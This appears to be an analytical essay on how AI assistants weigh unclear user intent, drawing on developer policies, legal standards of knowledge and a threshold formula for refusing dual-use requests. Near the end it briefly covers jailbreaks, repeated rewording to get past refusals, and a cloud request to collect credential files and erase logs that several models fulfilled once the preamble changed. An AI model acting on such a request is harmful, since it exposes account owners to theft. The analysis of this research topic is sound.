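# How much an AI assistant should investigate a user's intent before helping

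## What an assistant can do when a user's purpose is unclear

Developers train AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to help with almost anything, but also to withhold help that would let someone do serious harm. These aims conflict when a request is useful to both honest and dangerous people, because the assistant usually cannot tell which of them is writing. It can only infer the user's intent, meaning what they plan to do with the help. Pharmacists, gun dealers and bank clerks have the same difficulty with their customers, but legislators and courts have settled how much they must know or suspect before they have to stop a sale. The developers of AI assistants have mostly written the rules themselves.

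The question "Which household chemicals are dangerous to mix?" might come from a parent who has just found bleach next to the drain cleaner, a cleaner on the first day of a job, a crime novelist, someone whose eyes are already stinging in a small bathroom or, occasionally, a person who wants to hurt a flatmate. The parent needs to know that bleach gives off toxic gas when mixed with ammonia or acids, and the poisoner would want to know that first too. This makes the question a dual-use request, one whose answer serves both harmless and harmful purposes.

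The people who send these seven words differ only in what they will do afterwards, so an assistant can't tell them apart by reading the words more closely. The share of senders who mean harm, called the base rate, varies from one request to another. It is surely tiny for the question about mixing, and must be a good deal higher for a question about filling a closed room with the gas unnoticed.

### Five responses and two kinds of question

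The assistant has five options:

- It can help. For the bleach question, that means naming the combinations, the gases and what to do after breathing them.
- It can ask, and hold the answer back until the user replies.
- It can help in part, so that the user learns which products to keep apart but gets nothing on quantities or yield. Developers call such an answer a safe completion, and they also train models to produce it.
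- It can decline.
- It can pass the case to people, who can read the conversation, close the account or call the police.

Each of these options has a different drawback. Declining the parent's question is over-refusal, the failure to answer something that deserved an answer. Asking the user a question takes only a few seconds, but the person with stinging eyes may not want to wait.

Passing a case on also depends on people and systems outside the assistant. The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) public description of how its models should behave, forbids the model to act as an enforcer of law or morality, which rules out whistleblowing on its own initiative. OpenAI instead runs automated monitoring around the model. Human reviewers check what the monitoring finds, and OpenAI may then refer a case to the police if it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public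 safety.

An assistant can ask a clarifying question to find out what the user wants, such as a warning label for the cupboard or the chemistry for an exam. It can also ask a probing question to find out why the user wants it. Hardly anybody minds clarifying questions, but probing questions make users explain themselves, and the answers are useful only if the assistant has some reason to believe them.

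Most of the questions in OpenAI's worked examples are about what the user wants. Before booking a business trip to London, for instance, the assistant proposes non-stop flights, three nights near Canary Wharf and a $4,000 limit, and asks the user to confirm. But when a user asks for the personal mobile number of Toronto's mayor, the assistant declines, offers the public office contact, and invites the user to explain their purpose so it can help find an official channel. Lying about the purpose wouldn't help the user get the private number, because the assistant wouldn't provide it for any reason.

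The two kinds of question overlap in practice. An assistant that asks the clarifying question "Which products have you got under the sink?" also gets some evidence of the user's purpose, without accusing them of anything.

### What the assistant has to go on

When a user's purpose is unclear, an assistant can rely largely on how the request is worded. OpenAI wants its models to refuse requests for tips on getting away with shoplifting, but to tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, without detailed instructions. OpenAI concedes that thieves can read the shopkeeper's list too. It regards this as human misuse rather than AI misbehaviour, and leaves it to its usage policies, under which it can act against an account. It considers it impractical to withhold everything that could in theory serve a bad purpose.

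An assistant can also use earlier messages to judge a user's purpose. A question about bleach means something different after ten messages about a hated flatmate. But the conversation record can be incomplete or false. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system keeps only the newest and most relevant parts, so the model may no longer have access to an early threat. Developers using OpenAI's API can also insert "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, so a log in which the assistant has already agreed to help is weak evidence that it did.

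Those developers, whom Anthropic calls operators, also provide evidence through standing instructions that the user often does not see. If the instructions describe a helpline for poisoning accidents, different people are likely to be asking the bleach question. The assistant's information is still incomplete. OpenAI acknowledges that in applications built on its interface, the model cannot know whether there is a user other than the developer.

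Account data may include the user's age and memories from earlier chats. OpenAI's latest revision of the Model Spec, in October 2026, gave this material its own subsection. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as guidance on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the advice as adjusting to the user's history without overgeneralising from it, letting it override the details of the request or giving away private information. That would mean a grim joke should not make the assistant suspicious of a chemistry question three months later.

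Anyone can type "I operate a small retail store," and the assistant has no way to check whether it is true. In the shoplifting example, the assistant takes this claim at face value, which is reasonable when the stakes are so low. OpenAI is more cautious about political persuasion. In one example, a user who gives his age as 41 and mentions two young daughters asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The assistant offers general arguments for the other side but declines to tailor them to him. If it did tailor them, anyone could get a message aimed at a person they wanted to manipulate by posing as that person.

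### OpenAI's rules on intent

When OpenAI released the first Model Spec in 2024, *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "assume best intentions from the user or developer" among the default behaviours, followed by "ask clarifying questions when necessary". In the edition of October 27, 2025, the assumption of good intentions was a root-level rule, which neither developers nor users can override. Under this rule, an assistant reading ambiguous instructions should by default assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants, interpret them helpfully and respectfully, and avoid trivial clarifying questions. If only some reasonable readings of a request fit the rules, it should take the charitable reading and refrain from judging. For example, a user who types only "legal insider trading" should get an explanation of how company insiders may lawfully trade their own shares.

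How far an assistant should assume good faith depends mainly on the content requested. It should not give detailed, actionable steps for causing harm. A precise recipe for methamphetamine, for example, is forbidden in every context, including historical or informational questions. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, OpenAI wants the assistant to give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions or calculations. Investigating the user's intent would be pointless for a request like the recipe, because no answer could change the response.

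A good purpose does not make a forbidden method acceptable. If a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the assistant should decline the forgery and help with the claim. If a user states or implies a plan to do something illicit, OpenAI wants the assistant to take extra care and refuse even tasks it could otherwise help with.

OpenAI treats clarifying questions as a remedy for the risk that the assistant misunderstands a task. It separates this from the risk that the instructions themselves are harmful, for which the remedies are refusal and safe completion. When intent is unclear, the assistant should give an answer that works under several readings, or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask where appropriate. It should be more cautious when it can take actions such as deleting files, since the effects of a wrong guess may be irreversible. This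 advice is sensible for users who mean well but have expressed themselves badly, though it gives little guidance on whether to question someone who may mean harm.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI replaced this text with a new edition. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the highest-level prohibitions unchanged. In a passage he quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it substitutes its own judgement for the user's and risks paternalism. The passage is about users who might regret an angry email, and doesn't address users who might want to poison someone. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model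 little about difficult cases. His complaint is relevant here because requests with an unclear purpose are often difficult cases.

### Anthropic's rules on intent

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, generally favours sound values and judgement over strict rules. It keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would be very serious, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a fixed commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. It also warns that a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help even when that does not serve the person, may lead a model to treat protecting itself as part of its character. A rule to question everyone who mentions bleach could plausibly do similar harm.

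Askell and colleagues hold that unhelpfulness, including refusal, is "never trivially 'safe'", and that excessive caution is as real a risk as harm. They say Claude should treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. They also say operators need not justify reasonable product decisions, but get less benefit of the doubt the more harmful their instructions could be.

Since Claude typically cannot verify who is writing, Askell and colleagues propose that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in a given context and choose the response that would be the best policy across all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most senders intend harm, because those senders could do little damage with the answer or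 because everyone else benefits greatly from it.

Claude should answer the bleach question because nearly all of the thousand people asking it want to avoid an accident, and the few others learn roughly what they could read in the warning on the bottle.

The context a user gives changes who is likely to be asking and why. If a user asking about maximum doses claims to be a doctor, a harmless purpose is more likely, though people also claim such roles to trick the model. Context can also count against the user. Claude should explain how to reset the password of an online bank account, but should not help a user who wants to reset a grandmother's password to steal her money. The technical help is much the same in both cases, but the second user has volunteered a harmful purpose.

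The exercise bases the response on who is likely to be sending the message, but Claude has to estimate this itself. A model that overestimates how many of the senders are poisoners will refuse too often, even if it follows the method faithfully.

### Where the two companies differ

The two sets of rules give the same results on easy cases. Both assistants answer the bleach question, for example. Both companies start by assuming good faith, treat needless refusal as harmful, let the assistant refuse a user who states a bad purpose, and forbid it from providing some material whatever the user's reasons.

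OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how they want the assistant to decide on a response. OpenAI sorts requests largely by content and by who has the authority to change a rule, so intent matters mostly in borderline cases. For Anthropic, Askell and colleagues have Claude consider who is likely to send a request and weigh the harm some of them might do against the good the answer does the rest. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks OpenAI's latest revision has, if anything, widened the difference. OpenAI's approach makes responses easier to predict. Anthropic's works better when a request fits no category, but it relies on the model's estimate of who the senders are, which the model cannot check.

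Neither company sets a general standard for how much evidence of bad intent should change an assistant's response. For example, an assistant that has answered the bleach question may next read that the user's flatmate "deserves what's coming". This could be a threat or anger over a minor quarrel, such as one about the washing-up. The assistant has to decide whether the remark is enough evidence to change its response, and how hard to look for more.

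## Legal degrees of knowledge, from suspicion to awareness

A user's remark that a flatmate "deserves what's coming" is some evidence of bad intent. English and American law uses five relevant degrees of knowledge, running roughly from weak to strong: suspicion, reason to suspect, reasonable cause to believe, wilful blindness and actual knowledge. Some are subjective, so a court has to find out what the person really thought. The others are objective, so a court asks what a reasonable person with the same facts would have thought, and somebody can meet the standard without having noticed anything.

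### Suspicion and reason to suspect

The leading English definition of suspicion comes from the case of Hilda Da Silva. Her husband, Mario, managed coffee bars at King's Cross station in London and claimed wages for three people who were not working there. The money went into two bank accounts that she ran. A jury acquitted her of taking part in the fraud but convicted her of helping him keep the proceeds while "knowing or suspecting" that he was a criminal. The trial judge had told the jurors that "any inkling or fleeting thought" about the money would be enough to count as suspicion.

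In the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Hilda Gondwe Da Silva* (2006), Lord Justice Longmore held that those words were liable to mislead. To suspect something, a person must think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that it is true. A vague feeling of unease is not enough, but the suspicion need not be clear, firmly grounded or even reasonable. Longmore allowed for people who suspect something, think it over and honestly dismiss the idea, and said a jury might need a careful direction about them. Da Silva's conviction stood because the judges considered the error technical and thought the case against her was good.

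By this definition, most people who read the remark about the flatmate would suspect the user, because poisoning is a real possibility, even if a row about the washing-up is far more likely.

Da Silva's barrister had argued that nobody should be guilty because of an unreasonable suspicion. The Court of Appeal refused to add the word "reasonable", since Parliament had written "reasonable grounds to suspect" into a nearby section of the same Act and left it out of this one. The Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, which replaced those provisions, also uses both forms. The "reasonable grounds" form is objective, so it covers a clerk who had all the signs in front of him but suspected nothing. The judges expected suspicion without grounds to come up very rarely in a criminal court. It may be more common in language models, for example when a model treats a question about houseplants as suspect because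 it contains the word "poison".

### Reasonable cause to believe

"Reasonable cause to believe" is objective as well, but the facts must support a belief, not just a suspicion. It is close to "probable cause", the standard American police must meet before they arrest or search someone. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, notes that the US Supreme Court equates the two phrases. The Court has described probable cause as a reasonable ground for believing in a person's guilt, and has said the belief must be particular to the person being searched or seized. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), a survey of judges, quotes that passage alongside an admission by the District of Columbia Court of Appeals that the name is confusing, because an officer's belief can amount to probable cause without being "more likely true than false".

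The remark about the flatmate hardly supports a belief that the user is planning a poisoning, but that belief would be supported if the user next asked how to keep a sleeping person from noticing the gas.

### Wilful blindness and actual knowledge

When people avoid finding out what they would rather not know, courts sometimes treat them as if they knew. The US Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied everything except the cosmetic features of a fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where products usually carry no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy, and the lawyer found none.

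Justice Samuel Alito, writing for eight of the nine justices, gave two conditions for wilful blindness:

1. The defendant must personally think it highly probable that a certain fact is true.
2. The defendant must also do something on purpose to keep from finding out.

The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". Alito rejected both parts of that test because a known risk falls short of a high probability, and indifference requires no active effort to stay ignorant. Someone who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless, and someone who should have known of it but didn't is negligent. Pentalpha still lost. Alito could see no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to prepare an excuse.

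English judges have a similar idea called blind-eye knowledge. In a shipping case that the Court of Appeal quotes in Da Silva, Lord Scott held that the suspicion must be "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts". Otherwise people would be liable for failing to follow up a speculative worry, which he considered negligence at most.

Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented in the fryer case, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge, because a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that the wilfully blind are always as much to blame as those who know, and gave the example of a defence lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying. He wrote that their blame might depend on their reasons for staying blind.

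The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drafted in 1962 for state legislatures to adapt, addresses Kennedy's first point. Under section 2.02(7), people know a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. The section does not require deliberate avoidance, so a shopkeeper who is nearly sure of a customer's plan and sells anyway would count as knowing it.

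Actual knowledge, in the plain sense, is awareness that a fact is true. It doesn't require certainty. Kennedy pointed out that a judgement of probability often counts as knowledge in law, and that juries usually have to infer what someone knew from how they behaved. If a user types "I'm going to gas my flatmate tonight", the assistant has little left to infer, although the sentence could be a line from a novel.

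### What each degree triggers in three trades

US federal law applies these degrees to businesses that serve the public. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (2011) requires banks to report suspicious transactions, a duty that was still in the August 2026 edition. *Purpose of issue of prescription*, in the same code, makes the prescriber responsible for proper prescribing and gives the pharmacist who fills the prescription a "corresponding responsibility". The rule for gun sales is in a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 922(d).

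| Trade | Operative words | Kind of standard | What they trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction of at least $5,000 meets one of the listed grounds, such as funds from illegal activity | Subjective or objective | A report to the Treasury |
| Pharmacists | "knowingly filling" an order that only purports to be a prescription | Subjective | Penalties for the pharmacist, who therefore has to refuse |
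| Gun sellers | "knowing or having reasonable cause to believe" that the buyer belongs to a prohibited group, such as people convicted of serious crimes | Subjective or objective | The sale is a crime |

The bank has to act on the weakest evidence, but it only has to file a report. The gun seller and the pharmacist face punishment, but only at a higher degree of knowledge. American police follow a similar scale. An officer with reasonable suspicion may stop someone briefly and frisk them for weapons. An arrest requires probable cause, and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. According to *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, the law demands more evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

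The pattern has exceptions. Hilda Da Silva was guilty on suspicion alone, although English law offers a defence to people who report such a suspicion to the authorities. Pharmacists often have to make inquiries well before they know anything, because regulators expect them to resolve warning signs first.

An assistant could not copy the banks' order of steps. A bank's report is a mild measure because it goes to a government office and the customer usually doesn't hear about it. For someone chatting to an assistant, a report to the police is much worse than a refusal, and OpenAI reserves such reports for severe risks such as an imminent threat of violence. An assistant's milder options are to read the conversation more carefully and to ask a question, so these suit suspicion, while refusal fits better with a reasonable belief.

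The gun law also differs from the other two in what the seller has to know, which is mostly who the buyer is. Records can often settle that. An assistant is trying to judge what a user plans to do, and it has no records to check for that.

### The percentages judges give

A developer who wanted to train a model on these standards might look for numbers, and two surveys asked American judges for them. In 1981 McCauliff sent a questionnaire to every federal judge, including retired ones, and 195 completed it. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* surveyed 124 judges, all but three from state courts, at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. The table gives the average percentage of certainty that the judges attached to each standard. For the later survey, it also gives the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers varied.

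| Standard | McCauliff, average | *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 29.6% | 42.1% (22.5) |
| Reasonable cause to believe | 40.7% | – |
| Probable cause | 44.5% | 49.7% (16.6) |
| Preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) | 55.3% | 54.4% (5.4) |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90.3% | 90.1% (7.0) |

The averages rise in the expected order. The two surveys' results are close for the standards that juries use at the end of a trial, but much further apart for the early standards, which an assistant would need. In the later survey, the range within one standard deviation of the average for reasonable suspicion runs from about 20% to 65%. McCauliff's 166 answers on reasonable cause ran from 10% to 100%, with 52 judges choosing 30% and 40 choosing 50%. One judge left out reasonable suspicion because he had never heard of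 it.

The judges also gave reasonable cause a lower percentage than probable cause, although the Supreme Court treats them as the same thing. Several wrote to McCauliff to object to using percentages at all, most often because these standards call for qualitative judgements. Some added that the same words change their meaning from one kind of case to another.

These objections have some force, and neither survey used a random sample of judges. But the spread in the answers is a problem even for someone who objects to percentages. If experienced judges differ this much about a phrase they use at work, a developer who writes "reasonable suspicion" into a model's instructions gives little guidance to the model or to the people who grade its answers. Neither survey asked about plain suspicion as Longmore defined it. A 5% chance can be more than fanciful, so his standard is probably well below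 all the figures in the table.

All the averages are also far above the one in a thousand or one in a million at which Askell and colleagues would have Claude refuse the most dangerous requests. Claude would refuse these requests without suspecting anyone in particular, because the possible harm is large enough to justify refusing.

### Knowing about some customers and knowing about one

Suppose that one in 100,000 people who ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix means harm, and that a million people ask. The developer should expect about ten of them to mean harm, and can be more than 99.9% sure that at least one does. But the chance that any particular person asking means harm is still one in 100,000.

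American courts have dealt with this in cases against companies that serve millions of people. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs accused social media platforms of aiding an Islamic State terrorist attack, because the platforms knew the group's supporters were using their services and had not done enough to remove them. The Supreme Court held that this did not make the platforms accomplices, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Islamic State got any special treatment and the link between the platforms and the attack was too remote. Two years later, Mexico lost a similar case against American gun manufacturers. The justices had little doubt that the manufacturers knew some dealers were selling guns unlawfully, but Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which ones.

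The latest of these cases is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox sells internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the music companies sent it 163,148 software-generated notices, each identifying a connection used to share music illegally. Cox had a system of warnings and suspensions, but it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

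All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, but for different reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intends its service to be used for copyright infringement, and that serving the public while knowing some customers will infringe is not enough. Copyright owners can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or sold something with no substantial lawful use.

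Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought this went too far. She wrote that under the majority's rule, a provider would not be liable even if a customer told it that another provider had cut him off for piracy. Sotomayor would have let courts hold a provider liable as an accomplice if it knew enough about a specific wrongdoer. She found that Cox did not know enough, because each notice identified only an internet connection, which anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password could have used.

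Taamneh and the gun case support the view that a developer does not "know" a user's purpose just because it knows that some users have that purpose. *Cox* is less useful as a guide for assistants because it is a copyright ruling, and Thomas relied partly on the fact that Congress normally says so expressly when it wants to make one party liable for another's acts. An internet connection also carries whatever the customer sends through it, whereas an assistant reads the request and writes an answer. When a user has just described a plan to hurt someone, the AI assistant is much more like the shop assistant in Sotomayor's example than like Cox.

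### Whose knowledge counts when a model does the reading

The shop assistant in that example hears the customer and understands what he wants. When someone tells ChatGPT or Claude about a plan, often no human reads it. The model may infer the purpose, a classifier (a program that scores conversations for signs of misuse) may flag the exchange, or an employee of the developer may eventually read it.

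A model can write in its working notes that the user seems to be planning a poisoning and then answer the question anyway. Whether the model "thought" so in the sense Longmore's definition requires is a philosophical question, and none of the judges in these cases had to consider a machine that can read. The inference may also be lost when the conversation ends, without any person having learned of it.

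A classifier's flag is further from knowledge, because it is only a score above some threshold. The closest analogy in case law may be a drug dog's alert. *Getting Beyond Intuition* (2013) describes Moose, a detection dog that signalled drugs during a training exercise at a storage bin where the police had put none. A vague standard is usually useful because it lets an officer weigh everything he sees, but the article argues that this advantage nearly disappears when the evidence is a dog's alert, whose reliability can be measured from the dog's record.

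The same arithmetic applies to a classifier. Suppose one in a thousand users making a certain type of request means harm, and the classifier flags 90% of those who do and 1% of those who don't. About 8% of the flagged users will mean harm. That is more than a fanciful possibility, so a flag justifies suspicion in Longmore's sense. But 8% is well below the judges' average for reasonable suspicion in either survey, and far short of knowledge.

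The human reviewer fits the legal definitions best. If a reviewer reads the conversation and concludes that the user is serious, that is an ordinary belief, and a court could treat it as the company's own. But reviewers see few conversations, and see them late. What they know may also be divided among them. One might have read the threat against the flatmate, and another a question from the same account about ventilation. *The 'New' Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech* (Savage and McCrary, 2012) describes a "collective knowledge" doctrine that American prosecutors use to add together what different employees know. Under that doctrine, the company could know of a plan that no single reviewer had recognised. The doctrine covers employees, and it is an open question whether a court would also count what a model had inferred.

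The objective standards are more practical for deciding how an assistant should respond, as opposed to whom to sue. Without settling whether a model has a state of mind, a developer can ask a group of people what a reasonable person would believe after reading the same conversation, then compare their answers with the model's behaviour. The readers would need to see exactly what the model saw. If an early threat has dropped out of a long chat, the model no longer has access to it, even though the company's monitoring system may have kept it.

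### Whether a developer that avoids looking is wilfully blind

Alito's two conditions are fairly reassuring for most developers. Wilful blindness only substitutes for knowledge, so avoiding a fact can hardly be worse than knowing it. Every large developer surely believes it highly probable that some of its users mean harm, but knowing that general fact would not have made the platforms in Taamneh accomplices. The belief has to be about something more specific, such as what one user is planning.

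The second condition also excludes simple neglect. A developer that never builds a monitoring system may be careless, or reckless if it understands the danger, but it has not taken deliberate action to avoid learning about a particular user. A company meets both conditions if a reviewer reports that an account holder is probably planning a poisoning, and a manager then orders the team to stop reading that account so that the company can later deny having known. A company might also meet them if it hires outside auditors to look for dangerous users but withholds the worst conversations from them, much as Pentalpha kept its lawyer from learning about the copied fryer.

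The same test applies to the assistant's decision about whether to ask. An assistant that answers the bleach question without asking why is not willfully blind, since it has no reason to think harm probable. The doctrine gives it no general duty to investigate. But if the signs already point strongly to a poisoning, an assistant that avoids the obvious question so that it can keep helping is doing what Alito described.

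A developer may delete conversations quickly, or keep its staff from reading them, because users want privacy. Kennedy would have accepted that a person's reasons for staying ignorant might matter. Alito's conditions make no exception for good reasons, so the company's main protection is that it has no particular user in mind when it deletes the records.

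## Setting the level of suspicion that changes the response

An assistant that cannot see a user's purpose can turn away an honest person or help a malicious one. A developer can weigh these two mistakes against each other to set a threshold, the probability of harmful intent at which the assistant changes its response. The threshold depends on how much harm each mistake would do, so it should vary between requests.

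### The threshold formula

Let *B* be the value an honest user loses when the assistant declines, *H* the harm to be expected from helping a malicious user, and *p* the probability that this user is malicious. On average, helping is worth

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*

and declining is worth nothing. Declining is therefore better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

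If misuse would do as much harm as helping an honest user would do good, the threshold is 50%. If it would do 20 times as much harm (*H* = 20*B*), the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At *H* = 10,000*B*, the threshold is about 0.01%, or one person in ten thousand. An assistant can therefore be right to decline a request from someone who is almost certainly honest.

*H* is an average that includes malicious users who lose their nerve or fail. For catastrophic harms it is mostly guesswork, yet when *H* is large, making it ten times larger cuts the threshold to about a tenth.

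The formula also covers only two responses, helping fully and declining. Suppose a safe completion keeps 80% of the benefit to honest users and only 5% of the harm. With *H* = 20*B*, the full answer is best when *p* is below about 1%, the safe completion is best between about 1% and 44%, and declining outright is best above that. Complete refusals should therefore be rare where a good partial answer exists.

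### What the answer adds to what is freely available

Refusing does not prevent harm that would have happened anyway, so *H* should count only the expected harm the answer adds. Suppose an attack would do 10,000*B* of harm, but the answer raises its chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. *H* is then 10*B*, and the threshold rises from 0.01% to about 9%.

That difference can shrink over time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw then would have given attackers something no other tool offered. Every scanner now detects it, so Anthropic puts the gain to an attacker today at zero, although the model's output would be the same.

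Free availability also lowers *B*, because honest users can look things up too. If *B* and *H* shrink in the same proportion, the threshold doesn't change. But a determined attacker will probably spend an afternoon searching, while someone whose eyes are stinging from bleach fumes will not. Refusing to answer a question like that one therefore hurts the honest user much more than it hinders the poisoner.

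### A base-rate example

Suppose 100,000 people ask the same question and ten of them mean harm. A detector, which could be a classifier or the assistant's own judgement, catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. That 5% is about 5,000 honest users, so under 0.2% of the people it flags mean harm.

The flag is still informative, since it raises the probability of harmful intent from 0.01% to 0.18%. Whether that is high enough to act on depends on *H*. The table shows the total harm under each of three policies, counting both the honest users turned away and the malicious users helped.

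| Policy | Honest users turned away | Malicious users helped | Total cost if *H* = 20*B* | Total cost if *H* = 10,000*B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 0 | 10 | 200*B* | 100,000*B* |
| Decline only flagged users | about 5,000 | 1 | about 5,020*B* | about 15,000*B* |
| Decline everyone | 99,990 | 0 | 99,990*B* | 99,990*B* |

When *H* = 20*B*, the developer should ignore the detector and answer everyone. Acting on its flags would make sense only if it flagged fewer than 180 of the honest users. When *H* = 10,000*B*, declining the flagged requests results in by far the smallest total loss, even though nearly all the flagged users are honest.

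Anthropic made this second kind of choice when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected and accepted many false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A blocked query goes to a less capable model, currently Claude Opus 5, so an honest user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. This reduces *B* and makes a very low threshold easier to defend.

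In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the classifier had got better at telling harmless queries from dual-use ones, which is different from simply blocking less. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly get through, but professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still does not.

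### A policy for everyone who sends the message

The formula gives a threshold for the exercise in which Askell and colleagues have Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message. If *H* = 20*B* and there are a thousand senders, Claude should decline once 48 of them mean harm. If Claude should decline because one sender in a thousand means harm, *H* must be about 1,000*B*, and if one in a million is enough, *H* must be about a million times *B*. If Claude should answer even though most senders mean harm, *H* must be smaller than *B*.

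Picturing a crowd of senders also matches the assistant's actual position. People who send the same words in the same context get the same treatment, apart from random variation in the model's replies, so the assistant is in effect choosing a policy for all of them. If it misjudges a type of request, it will repeat the mistake whenever somebody sends one.

The comparison with a shop counter is also limited because an assistant in a text chat can't see a user's face or hear hesitation, and usually can't ask for a licence. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. A gun dealer could have complied with such an order by asking customers for their passports. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for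 everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards, so the assistant now has something like a licence for some professionals.

A pharmacist can also limit how many packets a customer buys, whereas anyone can copy an assistant's answer and pass it on. On the other hand, an assistant's refusal can be less effective than a pharmacist's, because the user may find the same answer on another website.

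The largest difference may be how easy it is to try again. A customer turned away by a gun dealer has to find another shop, and the dealer might remember their face. A user can reword a request in seconds. If a model declined a request nine times in ten, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried twenty times would have an 88% chance of getting an answer. Honest users are more likely to give up after one refusal, so a policy that looks worthwhile if we assume each person asks only once may turn away honest users and only delay the others.

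One advantage of having hundreds of millions of users is that a developer could try to measure what share of them are poisoners. A pharmacist may not meet enough poisoners in a career to learn this about their customers.

### How common malicious requests are

Most published figures don't measure malice. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analysed 777,453 English conversations from 2023, collected largely on a chatbot comparison site. OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged 3.65% of the users' messages, mostly for sexual content. Zeng and colleagues warn against treating rates from such a site, where people go to test models, as rates for ordinary use.

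Zeng and colleagues' results also suggest that a base rate depends on who uses a model as well as on the question. Across 24 models, the share of conversations whose first user message was flagged for harassment or hate ranged from 0.20% to 7.03%. They attribute most of this variation to the users each model attracts, so a developer who used another company's base rate could be badly wrong.

Studies of chats that people chose to share have similar limits. *ShareChat* (2025) found toxic user content in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations, depending on the detection method, but it counts rudeness as toxic. Aharon's *99% of Publicly Shared AI Chats are Safe, New Study Finds* reports that 99.06% of 13,455 publicly shared conversations contained no policy violation. People planning a crime are unlikely to publish the chat, so the true share of violations could well be higher than the remaining 0.94%.

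Companies' enforcement figures are large but hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 of the bans. The total includes bans for breaching its terms of service and its rules on where Claude is available. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts there are in total, so the share it banned is unknown. Separately, it studied 832 accounts that it had banned over malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, but these cases don't show how common such activity is. The company's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes its cases as the most notable ones, not as typical misuse.

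A developer can publish the share of its users who show signs of a given risk. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A similar estimate for people who intend to harm others, broken down by type of request, would be much more useful for setting thresholds than a count of bans.

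Outside researchers might be able to estimate some of these rates from old public chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had newer OpenAI models write the final replies in conversations from 2023 and 2024. For three recent models, the rates of bad behaviour were on average within roughly a factor of three of those in real use. The study measured the models' failures, not users' intentions. Even if the method worked equally well for intentions, an estimate of 2% could mean a true rate of 6%, which is above the 4.8% threshold.

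### Judging the content of a request

If developers can't verify a user's purpose and don't know how common bad purposes are, they could ignore what users say about themselves and judge only their requests. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue for this approach in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques.

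Their main example is a request to use Amazon cloud credentials to find every stored file with "password", "credential" or "key" in its name, download the files, and then erase the last 24 hours of activity logs. Three frontier models refused one version of the request but complied with another that asked for the same actions and differed only in its preamble.

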